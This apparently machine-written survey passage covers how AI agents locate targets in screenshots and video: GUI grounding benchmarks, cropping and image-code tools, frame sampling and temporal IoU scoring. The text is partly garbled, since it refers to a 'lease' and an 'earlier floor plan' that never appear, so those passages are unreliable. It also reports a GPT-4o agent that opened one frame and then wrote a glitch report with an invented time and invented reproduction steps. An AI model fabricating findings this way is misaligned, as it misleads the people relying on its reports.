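### Small targets on large screens

Agents that operate a computer have to find the right place to click, so most tests of how well they judge position use screenshots. Researchers call this skill GUI (graphical user interface) grounding. ScreenSpot-Pro is the usual test for professional software. According to *FocusUI* (2026), it has 1,581 tasks from 23 applications, with screenshots that average 3,267 × 1,727 pixels and go up to 6,016 × 3,384. A click counts as correct if it falls inside the box around the target.

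Scores have risen sharply. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 0.8% in the comparison in *GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% without tools, compared with 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *GroundAnything* (2026) reports a similar score for GPT-6 Astra, 93.17%.

The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), however, gives GPT-6 Astra only 80.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 88.1%. The two reported scores for GPT-6 Astra on this benchmark differ by 13 points, which is more than most of the gaps between leading models. The prompt, the image size and the amount of reasoning could all contribute, and OpenAI reports the highest score across reasoning effort settings. These scores show that the best models can now locate most controls, but they are a poor basis for ranking the models.

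Target size still matters a great deal for weaker models. Fu and colleagues grouped targets by how many of the vision encoder's patches they covered. Averaged over eight models, direct clicks succeeded on 7% of targets that covered less than half a patch and about 60% of those that covered at least one. In one case, GPT-6.1 Sol missed a 23 × 23 pixel icon in all three attempts, then hit it in all three after the researchers enlarged the screenshot by 50%, so it had evidently been looking for the right icon.

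PointerBench removes most of the resolution problem and still finds large errors. Sacco and colleagues built 1,500 tasks on screenshots of 1,024 × 768 pixels, which are small enough for Claude and GPT models to receive at full size. The tasks are split equally among spreadsheets, text documents and professional applications. Claude Fable 5 had the highest average score, 83.2%. It scored 97.6% on spreadsheets but only 69.6% on text, where the targets are much smaller. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the main kinds of target in the text tasks. A caret is a cursor position between two characters, and a region is a stretch of text or a form field that the model must enclose in a box.

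| Target (number of tasks) | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word (112) | 90.2 | 83.9 | 76.8 |
| Character (27) | 70.4 | 51.9 | 48.1 |
| Punctuation mark (23) | 78.3 | 39.1 | 56.5 |
| Caret (187) | 64.7 | 62.6 | 51.9 |
| Region (134) | 56.0 | 50.7 | 30.6 |

A box passes if it covers at least 90% of the target and the target fills at least 70% of the box. GPT-5.6 Sol cut off part of the target in 39.6% of the region tasks, while Claude Fable 5 more often drew the box too large. Cutting off part of the target is the worse mistake when an agent has to crop an invoice field and read it, because the crop may leave out an important digit.

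In the professional applications, icons made up 38.0% of the tasks and 57.3% of the failures of four leading models. An icon has no label to match with the instruction, so these failures probably include errors in recognizing icons as well as errors in locating them.

### Distance and direction in video

A screenshot has one fixed set of coordinates, but a video from a moving camera doesn't. If the camera shows a sofa, turns around and then shows a door, no single frame shows how far apart they are. The model has to work out how the camera moved and combine the views into one layout.

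Distance is hard to judge even within a single frame, because a small object nearby can look the same as a large one far away. For a simple camera, distance = focal length × real height / height in the image. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels, a door that is 2 metres high and takes up 400 pixels is 5 metres away. A model that assumes the door is 2.2 metres high will estimate the distance as 5.5 metres, even if it measures the image perfectly.

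Several benchmarks test these skills with questions about real videos. VSI-Bench has 5,155 questions on 288 first-person videos, according to *Dual-Pathway Geometry-Aware MLLM for Spatial Intelligence* (2026). *SpatialBench* (2025) has 3,193 questions on 117 videos from places such as city roads, forest trails and homes. Its questions range from judging the size of a room or the direction of an object to planning a route.

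*MMSI-Video-Bench* (2025) shows the widest gap between people and models. It tests scene layout, motion, planning, prediction and comparisons across videos. OpenAI's o3 scored 37.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 36.6% and GPT-4o 28.1%, while people averaged a reported 96.4%. People scored below that average on 12 of the 13 question types, so the true figure is probably nearer 95%. o3 scored below 47% on every question type.

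These models are from 2025 or earlier. Scores on screenshots rose very quickly over the following year, so the gap for video may now be much smaller. But the progress on screenshots may not carry over to video, because clicking on a control doesn't require a model to combine views from a moving camera.

### Detectors, grids and measurement

Software can locate many objects more precisely than a language model can. GUI-Lens, a system by Fu and colleagues, runs text recognition and an icon and panel detector on each screenshot, then adds the labels and box coordinates to the prompt. The model uses these as reference points while it chooses smaller and smaller crops, and the system converts the final point back to its position on the full screen. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Lens raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 74.8% to 87.9% and Gemma-4-31B's from 7.5% to 69.5%.

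The landmarks mainly helped weaker models. In a test on 300 tasks, removing them lowered DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score by 14.0 points but GPT-5.5's by only 1.0, which was not statistically significant. Removing the crops lowered every model's score more than removing the landmarks did. GUI-Lens also marks each proposed point on the image and asks the same model whether it is right. Removing this check reduced GPT-5.5's score by 1.7 points and the two weaker models' scores by five to six. A second look at a marked position therefore helps a little but is a weak substitute for a better view, which is consistent with the long series of failed adjustments to the lease.

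A detector can also number the objects it finds, so that the model only has to name a number. When Jahin and Parvez numbered the two candidate controls, GPT-5's score rose from 30% to 87%. This is an upper limit, because the marks came from the answer key and a real detector can miss the target. Claude Opus 4.7 rose only from 31% to 40%, which is worse than picking one of the two marks at random, so the method evidently doesn't suit every model. In a comparison by Fu and colleagues, a real detector, OmniParser V2, raised GPT-4o's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 0.8% to 39.5%.

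There is less evidence that overlaid grids help. Labelled lines every 100 pixels let a model read off roughly where something is, but it still has to estimate the position within a square, and the lines can hide small print. Neither GUI-Lens nor GUI-Primitives tested a grid, so the gains they found with boxes and marks may not apply to grids.

The natural way to fix the lease is to measure the page in code. A signature line is a long horizontal run of dark pixels, which a short program can find exactly, and text recognition can identify the label below it. The program can then calculate the size and position of each signature and check that its box doesn't overlap any text. This works well for lines, tables and other shapes with clear edges. To measure distances in a photograph or video, the program needs more information than the pixels provide, such as details of the camera and the size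 of an object in the scene, or a depth estimate from a specialist tool.

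## Whether cropping, zooming and image code help agents see

Measuring the lease in code would be an example of what researchers call "thinking with images". The model crops, enlarges or otherwise processes a picture during its reasoning, then reads the result before continuing. OpenAI's o3 popularised the approach, according to *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026). Some models call a ready-made crop tool and give it the coordinates of the area to crop. Others write short Python programs, which can also raise the contrast, straighten a tilted scan or measure a distance.

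Cropping, zooming and image code add more than 40 points in some experiments and nothing in others, depending on the model and the task. A closer look seems like it should help, because shrinking a large picture destroys small details.

### What a second look can add

The 20-pixel room labels in the earlier floor plan shrink to less than eight pixels for current Claude models. If the agent crops a 1,200 × 800 pixel piece from the original file, the piece is small enough to reach the model at full size, so its labels are 20 pixels high again. The crop adds information because it contains pixels that were lost when the full plan was shrunk.

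The same crop adds no detail if the tool takes it from the shrunken copy. Enlarging the piece brings the label back to 20 pixels, but the software computes the extra pixels from their neighbours, so a 3 that has blurred into an 8 stays blurred at the larger size. Reloading the original picture and displaying it again doesn't help either, because the system shrinks it the same way.

Enlarging an image can help even when it adds no information, because it spreads a small object over more of the encoder's patches. That would explain why GPT-6.1 Sol could hit a tiny icon once researchers enlarged the screenshot by half. Code can also measure visible features. For example, a program that adds up dark pixels can establish that one band is 5% stronger than another, which a model may not be able to judge from the image alone.

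A crop may also give the model evidence it already has. *Thinking Once Is Enough* (2026) argues that the first encoding of the full image can contain what the question requires, but that the model fails to pass this information on to its later reasoning. For such cases, the paper proposes improving how the model uses that first encoding.

### Two agents with their tools switched off

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to identify the material of a glove in a street-food picture. The agent writes and runs a program before answering, but the program only reloads and displays the original picture. A model without tools gets the answer right at the first attempt.

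To see how typical this is, Guo and colleagues tested two open agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, on 15 benchmarks of photographs, text recognition, charts and mathematical or logical reasoning. Both agents write code, run it and use the resulting image, number or text in their reasoning. The researchers compared each agent with the same agent under a prompt that forbade code, and with a "Pure-Text Reasoner", which sees the picture but reasons only in words. They trained this reasoner from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples from DeepEyesV2's training pool, after another model had rewritten them to remove the tool calls.

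Switching off the tools changed most scores only slightly. On V\* Bench, where the model must find small details in large photographs, DeepEyesV2 fell from 82.2% to 80.6% and Thyme rose from 82.7% to 83.8%. The Pure-Text Reasoner scored 83.2%. Of the problems each model solved with tools available, 96.0% of Thyme's and 93.2% of DeepEyesV2's were also solved by at least one of the two alternatives.

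These two percentages are weaker evidence against the tools than they seem. Thyme called a tool on only about 800 of more than 28,000 problems, so tool results could not have made a difference on the rest. DeepEyesV2 called one on practically every problem, but the 93.2% counts a problem as solved if either alternative solved it. Going by the counts for each benchmark, DeepEyesV2's tool-free version solved only about 85% of the problems it solved with tools.

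The more informative analysis covers only problems where the agent called a tool. On each problem, the agent could be right or wrong with tools and right or wrong without them, which gives four possible outcomes. The percentages in the table compare each agent with the same agent without tools.

| Outcome | Without tools | With tools | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | right | right | 52.3 | 71.3 |
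| Both wrong | wrong | wrong | 29.0 | 20.3 |
| Repaired | wrong | right | 9.3 | 4.5 |
| Harmed | right | wrong | 9.4 | 4.0 |

DeepEyesV2's accuracy is 61.6% with tools ("both right" plus "repaired") and 61.7% without them ("both right" plus "harmed"). So the tools changed the outcome on almost a fifth of the problems but did not improve accuracy overall.

Some of those changes are probably chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on two runs. Chance would produce about as many repairs as harms, which is the pattern in DeepEyesV2's results. When Guo and colleagues repeated their tests, scores moved by at most 1.3 points, but many answers can flip without changing the total much. Running the tool-free version twice and counting the flips would show how many repairs were due to the tools.

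Tools also helped on some tasks and hurt on others, which the totals don't show. On TreeBench, a test of structured reasoning about natural scenes, DeepEyesV2's tools repaired 19.3% of the answers and harmed 10.9%. On OCRBench, a test of reading text, they repaired 1.3% and harmed 6.5%. Thyme called a tool on only 123 of the reasoning problems, but its tools repaired 22.0% of those (about 27) and harmed 3.3% (about four). That difference is too large to be chance, so Thyme does seem to benefit from code on the few reasoning problems where it uses it.

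### Writing the call or seeing the result

A tool call's result could give the model new information, or writing the call could help the model organise its thoughts. Guo and colleagues separated these two effects by editing finished trajectories and having the agent answer again. They kept the code but blanked out its result in the format-only version, and kept the result but removed the code in the result-only version.

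DeepEyesV2 scored 88.1% on the chart benchmark ChartQA with both its code and the code's result, 87.1% with only the code, 80.2% with only the result, and 83.3% with tools forbidden. Most of the benefit on charts therefore came from writing the code, and seeing the result added little. Removing either the code or the result barely changed the scores of Thyme, which is expected because it rarely calls a tool.

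In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed the returned images during training as well. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 tool-using examples, one that received its crops and one that received only a line of text saying the image had been skipped. The version without crops averaged 71.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 69.8% for the version with crops. Shao and colleagues think the useful part is the text of the call, in which the model has to state what it is looking for and where.

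But the original model, answering directly without any tool training, averaged 73.9% on the same six benchmarks. Both trained versions scored lower, so the experiment mostly shows that a model can do without crops that weren't helping it. Shao and colleagues limit their claim to current benchmarks and say that no one has yet built tasks that really depend on the returned pixels.

Thyme, DeepEyesV2 and the model that Shao and colleagues trained are all small, with about seven billion parameters each. The tool-free versions of Thyme and DeepEyesV2 also had to follow an instruction that their training hadn't prepared them for, which may have lowered their scores and made the tools seem more helpful than they are.

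### Models that do look at their crops

Researchers can check whether an agent's crops matter in two simple ways. *CodeV* (2025) has another model inspect each crop and counts how many correct answers come with at least one crop that contains the object in question. This shows whether the agent looked in the right place, though it may have known the answer already. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) replaces the crops with pieces from the wrong part of the picture and checks whether the final answer changes.

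Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, applied a similar replacement to six open models and found that the effect differed sharply between them. With random crops, the score of DeepEyes (the predecessor of DeepEyesV2) on V\* Bench went from 83.3% to 83.8%, so the model evidently wasn't relying on its crops. Mini-o3 fell from 87.8% to 23.6%, and Qwen3-VL-8B from 91.1% to 30.4%. Part of the drop came from runs that never reached an answer, because these models often detected that they had received the wrong crop and kept requesting another until they hit the limit on tool calls. When the researchers forced an answer at the limit, accuracy was still far below normal.

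The models that depended on their crops also gained the most from cropping. On VisualProbe, a harder test of visual search, cropping raised Mini-o3 from 33.7% to 55.0% and Qwen3-VL-8B from 36.9% to 48.6%, while DeepEyes stayed at 42.9%. But Wang and colleagues attribute most of the gains to a minority of runs in which the model used its tools well. In other runs, it ignored the tools' output or kept cropping after reaching the right answer.

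Whether a tool helps seems to depend heavily on whether the model has trained with it. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two models a crop tool and averaged their scores over six benchmarks. The average fell from 48.4% to 42.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had never trained with such a tool, and rose from 53.0% to 61.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B, whose developers had trained it with one.

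Ma and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to use the tool and inspected problems that it still got wrong. In 99 of these, the model had called the tool. The crop missed the target in 52 cases, and in ten the target was hard to make out even in the right crop. In the other 37, the crop contained enough evidence for a person to answer, but the model still answered wrongly. These are the clearest perception failures, because a better view would not have helped. The researchers also examined 100 failures in which the model hadn't called the tool, and judged that it should have done so in 82.

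### The strongest case for image code

The largest gains are on VIALS, a benchmark of 161 questions about images from working laboratories, such as gels, cell counts and maps of plasmids (small rings of DNA). *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models first on the image alone and then as agents that could crop, zoom and measure with code. The table gives accuracy in percent. All agents ran in the same harness, OpenCode.

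| Model | Image alone | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.4 | 65.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 20.9 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.5 | 60.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 20.5 | 45.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5 | 40.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.5 | 35.2 |
| GLM-4.6V | 10.8 | 7.0 |

Lau and colleagues conclude that the models have much of the necessary scientific knowledge but can't apply it through direct vision. As evidence, they found that when the models had only the image, 83% to 93% of each model's errors were mistakes in reading or interpreting it, most often in counting. Few were mistakes in calculation or scientific principle.

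Tools help much more on VIALS than they help DeepEyesV2 on V\* Bench, partly because V\* Bench leaves less room for improvement. DeepEyesV2 already solves four-fifths of V\* Bench without tools, whereas the best models on VIALS solve about a quarter. Measuring the image also helps with VIALS questions. One asks which features on a plasmid map are at least 600 base pairs long. GLM-4.6V answered from the typical length of such features, but a program can measure them on the map.

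Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 are also far more capable than a seven-billion-parameter agent and better at writing code that does what they intend. GLM-4.6V's decline shows that even on a suitable task, tools don't help a model that can't use them well.

DeepEyesV2 generated 445 tokens per problem with tools and 413 without, so its tool use was rather perfunctory. The agents on VIALS used 10 to 432 times as many tokens as the same models did on the image alone, so some of their improvement may come from extra reasoning rather than better views of the image. A run without tools but with the same token budget would separate the two effects. Extra reasoning alone seems unlikely to explain a gain of 40 points when most of the original errors were misreadings, but its exact share is unknown.

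The harness makes a difference too. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 49.1% in OpenAI's own Codex, almost nine points more than in OpenCode.

### Knowing the right tools is not enough

*VTC-Bench* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can combine many image operations. It has 680 problems and 32 tools from OpenCV, a standard image-processing library. The reference solutions take five steps on average. Models can call the tools directly or write their own code.

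Writing code raised GPT-5.2's score from 36.0% to 44.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 44.4% to 51.2%, the highest of the 19 models. All four sizes of Qwen3-VL-Instruct lost between two and three points, including the 8B model that gained eight points from a crop tool in the tests by Ma and colleagues. The tasks are different, but learning to crop evidently doesn't make a model good at image processing in general.

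Tools helped most when a simple correction could make the picture legible. On text in degraded images, Gemini 3 Pro went from 27 to 37 correct answers out of 50 with tools. Tools were less reliable for counting, where code lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro from 42 to 32 correct answers out of 85. To count objects with a program, the model has to choose settings that separate them from the background and from each other. If it chooses badly, the program returns a precise but wrong number.

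To test whether the models failed because they didn't know which tools to use, Zhu and colleagues included the tools from the reference solution in the prompt for three of them. Scores rose modestly for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-30B and marginally for DeepEyes. The researchers attribute this to the models' inability to work out the steps. But the models still had to run the tools and interpret the results, so they may have misread them, and the test doesn't separate planning errors from perception errors.

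At least some failures come from the last step. Zhu and colleagues show a case in which the model misses the correct target because it adopts a tool's output as the answer without comparing it with the original picture. They also describe the opposite mistake, in which a model draws circles and lines using its own estimate of where the objects are, without first extracting their coordinates, so the drawing only repeats the model's original error.

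### More inspection does not mean better answers

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) runs the VIALS questions on newer models, all of which have code and image tools. It scores them more strictly than the original benchmark, counting a task only if the model gets it right in all three attempts. In the 6 November results, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, or 103 of the 161 tasks, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63%.

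Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. Sonnet may need the extra calls to reach the same result, but the number of tool calls is a poor guide to how well an agent sees. On VTC-Bench, GPT-5.2 made about 13 calls per problem when calling its tools directly, and only about two of them contributed to the answer. It scored ten points lower than Gemini 3 Flash, which made about two calls per problem.

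The leading models differ more in how consistently they solve tasks than in how many they can solve at least once. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three-quarters of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, but Kimi solved only 45% in all three. An agent can therefore read an image correctly in one attempt and misread it in another with the same tools.

One task shows how differently the models work. The model must estimate the molecular weight of the protein in spot 22 of a gel image, where each spot's vertical position depends on its protein's weight. The correct range is 40 to 50 kilodaltons (kDa).

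GPT-6 Astra opened the image, enlarged it to four times its width and height, looked again and answered correctly. The original was only 412 × 409 pixels, small enough for the model to receive at full resolution, so the enlargement added no information. But it spread the picture over about 2,700 patches instead of 169, at OpenAI's patch size. The model might have answered correctly from the first view, so it is unclear whether it needed the enlargement. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns to reach the same answer. It measured the reference bands on the gel and calculated that the faint spot lay at about 48.7 kDa and the printed label "22" at about 53 kDa.

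Grok 4.7 viewed the image 20 times over 27 turns, with grids, reference lines and contrast thresholds, and answered 50 to 70 kDa. In its last annotated picture, it circled the printed number and the tip of the arrow, and Artificial Analysis suggests it based its estimate on these instead of the spot. If so, the extra views and guide lines couldn't correct the answer, because Grok used them to measure the wrong thing.

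## How agents miss or misdate events in video

An agent can view a whole gel image at once and then enlarge the part it needs. With a video, it first has to look at the right second, and usually receives only a small share of the frames. Phones typically record about 30 frames per second, so an agent that receives one frame per second gets about 3% of the frames.

### How a video becomes a set of frames

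The harness or the model's provider takes still frames from the video at intervals, and each frame is then resized and encoded like any other picture. By default, Gemini samples one frame per second, according to Google's *Video understanding*. Each frame uses 258 visual tokens, or 66 at low resolution, and sound adds 32 tokens per second. A second of video with sound therefore uses about 300 tokens, or about 100 at low resolution, so a model with room for a million tokens can take in roughly one hour of video, or three hours at low resolution.

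Token use rises quickly with the frame rate. At one frame per second, an hour of video takes 928,800 tokens (3,600 frames at 258 tokens each). At ten frames per second, it would take over nine million. Some harnesses also cap the total number of frames, so longer videos have longer gaps between frames. If a harness spreads 96 frames over an 11-minute video, they are about seven seconds apart.

The model also needs the time of each frame. The harness can write the time as text before each frame, such as "10.2s", or print it on the frame itself. Position embeddings, the numbers that mark each token's place in the input, can also encode the time. A model that fails to track these times can recognise an event but give the wrong second for it.

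### The chance of catching an event

Suppose a tool takes a frame every D seconds and an event lasts d seconds. If the event is shorter than the gap between frames, a frame catches it only if it starts in the last d seconds before that frame. If the event is equally likely to start at any point in the gap, the chance of this is d/D. If the event lasts at least as long as the gap, a frame always catches it. In general:

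chance of at least one frame = min(1, d/D)

If an agent samples one frame every 10 seconds, a 3-second event has a 30% chance of appearing in at least one frame. At one frame per second, that event always appears, but a 0.2-second event, such as a ball touching a line, has only a 20% chance.

Recognising an action often takes at least two frames, which are guaranteed only if the event lasts at least twice as long as the gap between sampled frames. If it lasts between one and two gaps, the chance of capturing a second frame is the event's length divided by the gap, minus one. For example, a 3-second throw sampled every two seconds always appears in at least one frame, but appears in two only half the time.

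An agent often can't identify an event from one frame because the frame shows objects and postures but no movement. A still of a courier with a paper bag in mid-air could show someone throwing the bag, dropping it or catching it. A still of food on the ground doesn't show how it got there. Even two frames can mislead. If one shows an argument and the next shows spilled food, the argument may have caused the spill, or the courier may have tripped in between.

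### The courier and the game glitch

An agent can get an event wrong because the sampling skipped the event, because it misread the action in the right frames, or because it never looked at the frames it had. Two failed TOBench runs show how these causes differ.

In the first, a customer complains that a food courier smashed an order and ate part of it, and supplies a video as evidence. The agent must look up the courier in a spreadsheet, review the video and write an investigation report. Its rules allow it to report only directly visible behaviour, and to recommend a penalty only if the video clearly supports one.

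The agent, running on MiniMax M2.5, opened seven frames, from seconds 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 55, and concluded that there was no evidence of aggressive behaviour. According to Pi3AI, the agent missed the courier deliberately throwing the food and a confrontation over a tip. If the throw took three seconds, frames ten seconds apart had a 30% chance of catching it.

Pi3AI attributes the error to both the fixed ten-second sampling and the model's poor understanding of cause and effect in video, but doesn't establish whether any of the seven frames shows the throw. If one does, the agent misread it, and more frames might not have helped. If none does, the agent still drew the wrong conclusion, because seven stills can't show that nothing happened between them. The token budget hardly justifies the gaps, since a full minute of video at one frame per second takes only about 18,000 tokens at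 Google's rates.

The second run is a clearer case of not looking. A game tester supplies a Minecraft recording and wants a report on a glitch that duplicates enchanted gear. The agent has to find when the glitch first happens and save three frames, from that moment and from two seconds before and after it. GPT-4o exported nine frames, one per second, but opened only the first. It saved the frame at second 0 as the "before" picture, then wrote a report with an invented time for the glitch and invented steps to reproduce it. It named the file after "infinite diamonds", although the tester had asked about enchanted gear.

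GPT-4o did not use eight of the frames it already had, so denser sampling would not have helped. Those frames might well have been enough, since a duplicated item usually stays in the inventory after it appears. GPT-4o averaged 8.4 tool calls per task on TOBench, by far the fewest of the commercial models, so it probably stopped too early on other tasks too. Newer models made two to three times as many calls, which suggests they make this mistake less often.

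Anyone who knows when an event happened can usually tell from the log what went wrong. The event fell between the exported frames, the agent never opened a frame that shows it, or the agent opened the frame and misread it.

### Scoring an answer in time

Temporal intersection over union (temporal IoU) measures how closely the interval an agent gives for an event matches the true one. It divides the time the two intervals share by the total time they cover, so a perfect answer scores 1. If an event runs from second 12 to second 15 and the agent answers 10 to 20, the intervals share three seconds out of ten, and the score is 0.3.

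An answer that contains the whole event still loses points if it is too long. To score above 0.3, it must be less than three and a third times as long as the event. An answer that has the same length as the event, d seconds, but starts s seconds early or late scores (d − s)/(d + s). For a 3-second event, the score drops to 0.3 when the answer is about 1.6 seconds off.

This makes the measure harsh on very short events. *VideoZeroBench* (Meng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an event that lasts 0.04 seconds, or one frame at 25 frames per second. A model that answered 135 to 137 seconds had found the event but scored only 0.02. The measure also gives a near miss the same score as a wild guess. For the event at 12 to 15 seconds, the answers 15 to 18 and 300 to 303 both score zero.

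### VideoZeroBench

VideoZeroBench came out in April 2026, and Meng and colleagues have since added newer models. It has 500 questions about 138 YouTube and Bilibili videos averaging 11 minutes. The answers are short and exact, such as a number or a single word. The questions depend on small objects, fleeting events or evidence from several parts of a video, and 216 of them need only one frame. The question writers could consult Gemini and aimed to expose the models' weaknesses, so the scores describe hard cases rather than everyday use.

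The benchmark tests each model on the same questions at five levels:

1. The model receives the whole video and the question, with text hints that give the times and the regions of the frame where the evidence is.
2. It receives the times but not the regions.
3. It receives no hints.
4. Its answer at level 3 must be correct, and in a separate request it must name the time of the evidence with a temporal IoU above 0.3.
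5. It must also draw boxes around the evidence, at times the benchmark supplies, with an average overlap above 0.3.

The table shows the percentage of all 500 questions that selected models passed at each level. The human scores come from 20 people who answered a random sample of 50 questions.

| Model | 1: time and place hints | 2: time hints | 3: no hints | 4: correct time | 5: correct time and place |
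|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 40.0 | 33.0 | 24.8 | 14.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.0 | 22.2 | 18.8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.6 | 20.6 | 17.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 28.4 | 21.4 | 9.6 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Humans | – | – | 67.6 | 63.5 | 55.8 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of 19 models, answered 124 questions correctly without hints. It also gave the right time for 71 of them, and the right time and place for nine. Part of the drop comes from missing annotations, since only 442 questions have a marked time and 320 have both a marked time and place. Even among those 320, the model got the answer, time and place all right for only 2.8%.

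The correct answers outside the 1.8% weren't necessarily guesses, because the answer, the times and the boxes come from separate requests, and a model can read a detail without being able to draw an accurate box around it. Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged a box overlap of only 10.2% even though the benchmark told it which frames to mark, so poor boxes probably explain most of the drop from level 4 to level 5. Loosening both thresholds to 0.1 raises Gemini 3 Pro's level 5 score only from 1.0% to 3.4%. Some correct answers must still be guesses, since Gemini 3 Pro got 6.8% of the questions right with no video or sound.

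### Search or recognition

The first three levels show roughly how much a model's score drops because it can't find the evidence. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 24.8% without hints, 33.0% when given the time, and 40.0% when given both the time and the place, so failing to find the evidence lowered its score by about 15 points. It still got 60% of the questions wrong with both hints, so it must also have trouble recognising, counting or reasoning about what the video shows.

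But because these hints are only text, they can't supply a frame that the sampling skipped or restore a digit that resizing blurred. Meng and colleagues therefore also tested three models on edited videos, controlling the total number of visual tokens. Gemini 3 Pro scored 17.0% on the full video, 21.6% when it saw only the relevant segments, and 41.2% when it also received crops of the relevant regions.

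Gemini 3 Pro scored 21.6% when it saw only the right segment of the video, barely more than the 20.6% it scored when a text hint gave the time. It scored 41.2% when it saw the right crop of the frame, but only 23.6% when a text hint gave the place. Small details within the frame were evidently a bigger obstacle for it than finding the right moment. Sharper detail may not explain the whole gain, because a crop also removes other objects that the model might count by mistake.

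More frames did not reliably help either. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 10.4% with 96 frames and 9.6% with 384, and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B went from 8.8% to 7.8%. For an 11-minute video, going from 96 to 384 frames cuts the gap between frames from about seven seconds to less than two, which raises the chance that at least one frame shows a 3-second event from 43% to 100%. These models apparently couldn't use the extra frames. Skipped frames may matter more to a stronger model, which is more likely to recognise the event once it sees it.

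### Teaching models to tell the time

The simplest fix is to tell the model when each frame occurs. *TimeLens* (2025) compares several ways to do this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three sets of videos. Writing the time in seconds before each frame worked best, with a temporal IoU of 49.4% averaged over the three sets. Writing the frame number there instead gave 43.2%. Printing the time on the picture gave 46.6%, and listing all the times once in the prompt gave 41.3%.

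Position embeddings came last with 39.6%, but differences in training could explain part of the gap. The scores for that method are identical to those *TimeLens* reports for Time-R1-7B, a separately trained model.

Another approach, *T2SGrid* (2026), arranges frames in a grid so that a model can read their order from their position. It raised the average temporal IoU of LLaVA-OneVision1.5-8B, a model trained only on still images, by 14.3 points. Qwen3-VL-8B, which already uses written timestamps, gained much less. On the older Charades-STA test, its share of answers with a temporal IoU of at least 0.3 rose from 69.3% to 71.4%.

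Results on older tests should be read with some caution because the tests' time labels can be wrong. *TimeLens* found inaccurate time labels on 34.9% of the samples in Charades-STA. Some open models outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro with the original labels, but Gemini scored well above them after human annotators corrected the labels.

Training models to locate events in time brings larger gains. The TimeLens models learned by reinforcement learning, trying many answers and receiving rewards for good ones based on temporal IoU. Averaged over the three corrected sets, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 34.1% to 50.3% and Qwen3-VL-8B from 51.5% to 58.0%. A training run at reduced resolution took just over four hours on eight H20 GPUs, which is little compute by the standards of the field.

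Having the model reason in writing before each answer nearly doubled training time and lowered the average from 49.4% to 47.2%. *TimeLens* concludes that finding a moment depends mainly on perception. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Aware Reasoning Optimization for Video Temporal Grounding*, instead blame superficial reasoning, and they reward the model for reasoning that depends on specific events and times. Both could be right, since reasoning that never mentions a time is unlikely to help a model work out when an event happens.

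A reward based on temporal IoU has the weakness that every complete miss scores zero, so the model can't learn that one miss was closer than another. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TimeLens2*, add a second reward:

reward = exp(−W/L)

W is the average distance the answer would have to move to match the event, and L is the length of the event. For an event at 12 to 15 seconds, an answer of 15 to 18 would have to move three seconds, which is also the event's length, so it scores exp(−1), or about 0.37. An answer of 300 to 303 scores almost zero.

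Their 8B model gained 18.1 points over Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over seven benchmarks. Part of that gain comes from better training data, including 93,232 new examples that several other models helped label and check. The model's average temporal IoU is still only 48.0%, so even a model trained for this task often gives an interval noticeably too wide, too narrow or misplaced.

### Searching from coarse to fine

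An agent can also sample frames more densely from the relevant part of the video. *Towards Agentic Video Corpus Moment Retrieval* (2026) does this in two passes. The model first receives evenly spaced frames with their times and picks an interval. The system then widens that interval by one frame gap at each end, samples denser frames from it and queries the model again.

The wider interval is needed because the event may have started or ended between sampled frames. With frames ten seconds apart, an event visible only at second 20 could have started any time after second 10 and ended any time before second 30. Viewing that stretch at one frame per second takes 21 frames. For an hour of video, the coarse and fine passes together take about 380 frames, compared with 3,600 for viewing the whole hour at one frame per second.

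But if the first pass misses the event, the second will probably look in the wrong place. With frames sampled ten seconds apart, 70% of 3-second events would fall between frames, and the model would need a clue from the surrounding frames to find them. When Meng and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-4B pick a time window first and then answer from denser frames, its score on VideoZeroBench fell from 7.8% to 7.0%. The drop is only four questions, but they attribute it to wrong windows. VideoChat-R1.5, a model designed to zoom in repeatedly, scored 1.8 points higher with three rounds of search than with one, but it never gave both a correct answer and the right time for the same question.

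Some newer systems try to recover from a bad first guess. *CADER* (2026) searches further only when the model has low confidence in its first answer. If a check rejects a segment, the system identifies the parts already tried and prompts the model to choose a different one. It then samples fewer frames from the rejected parts and keeps the normal rate elsewhere. *LoopSeek* (2026) uses a separate verifier to judge whether each frame shows the evidence before another model answers the question.

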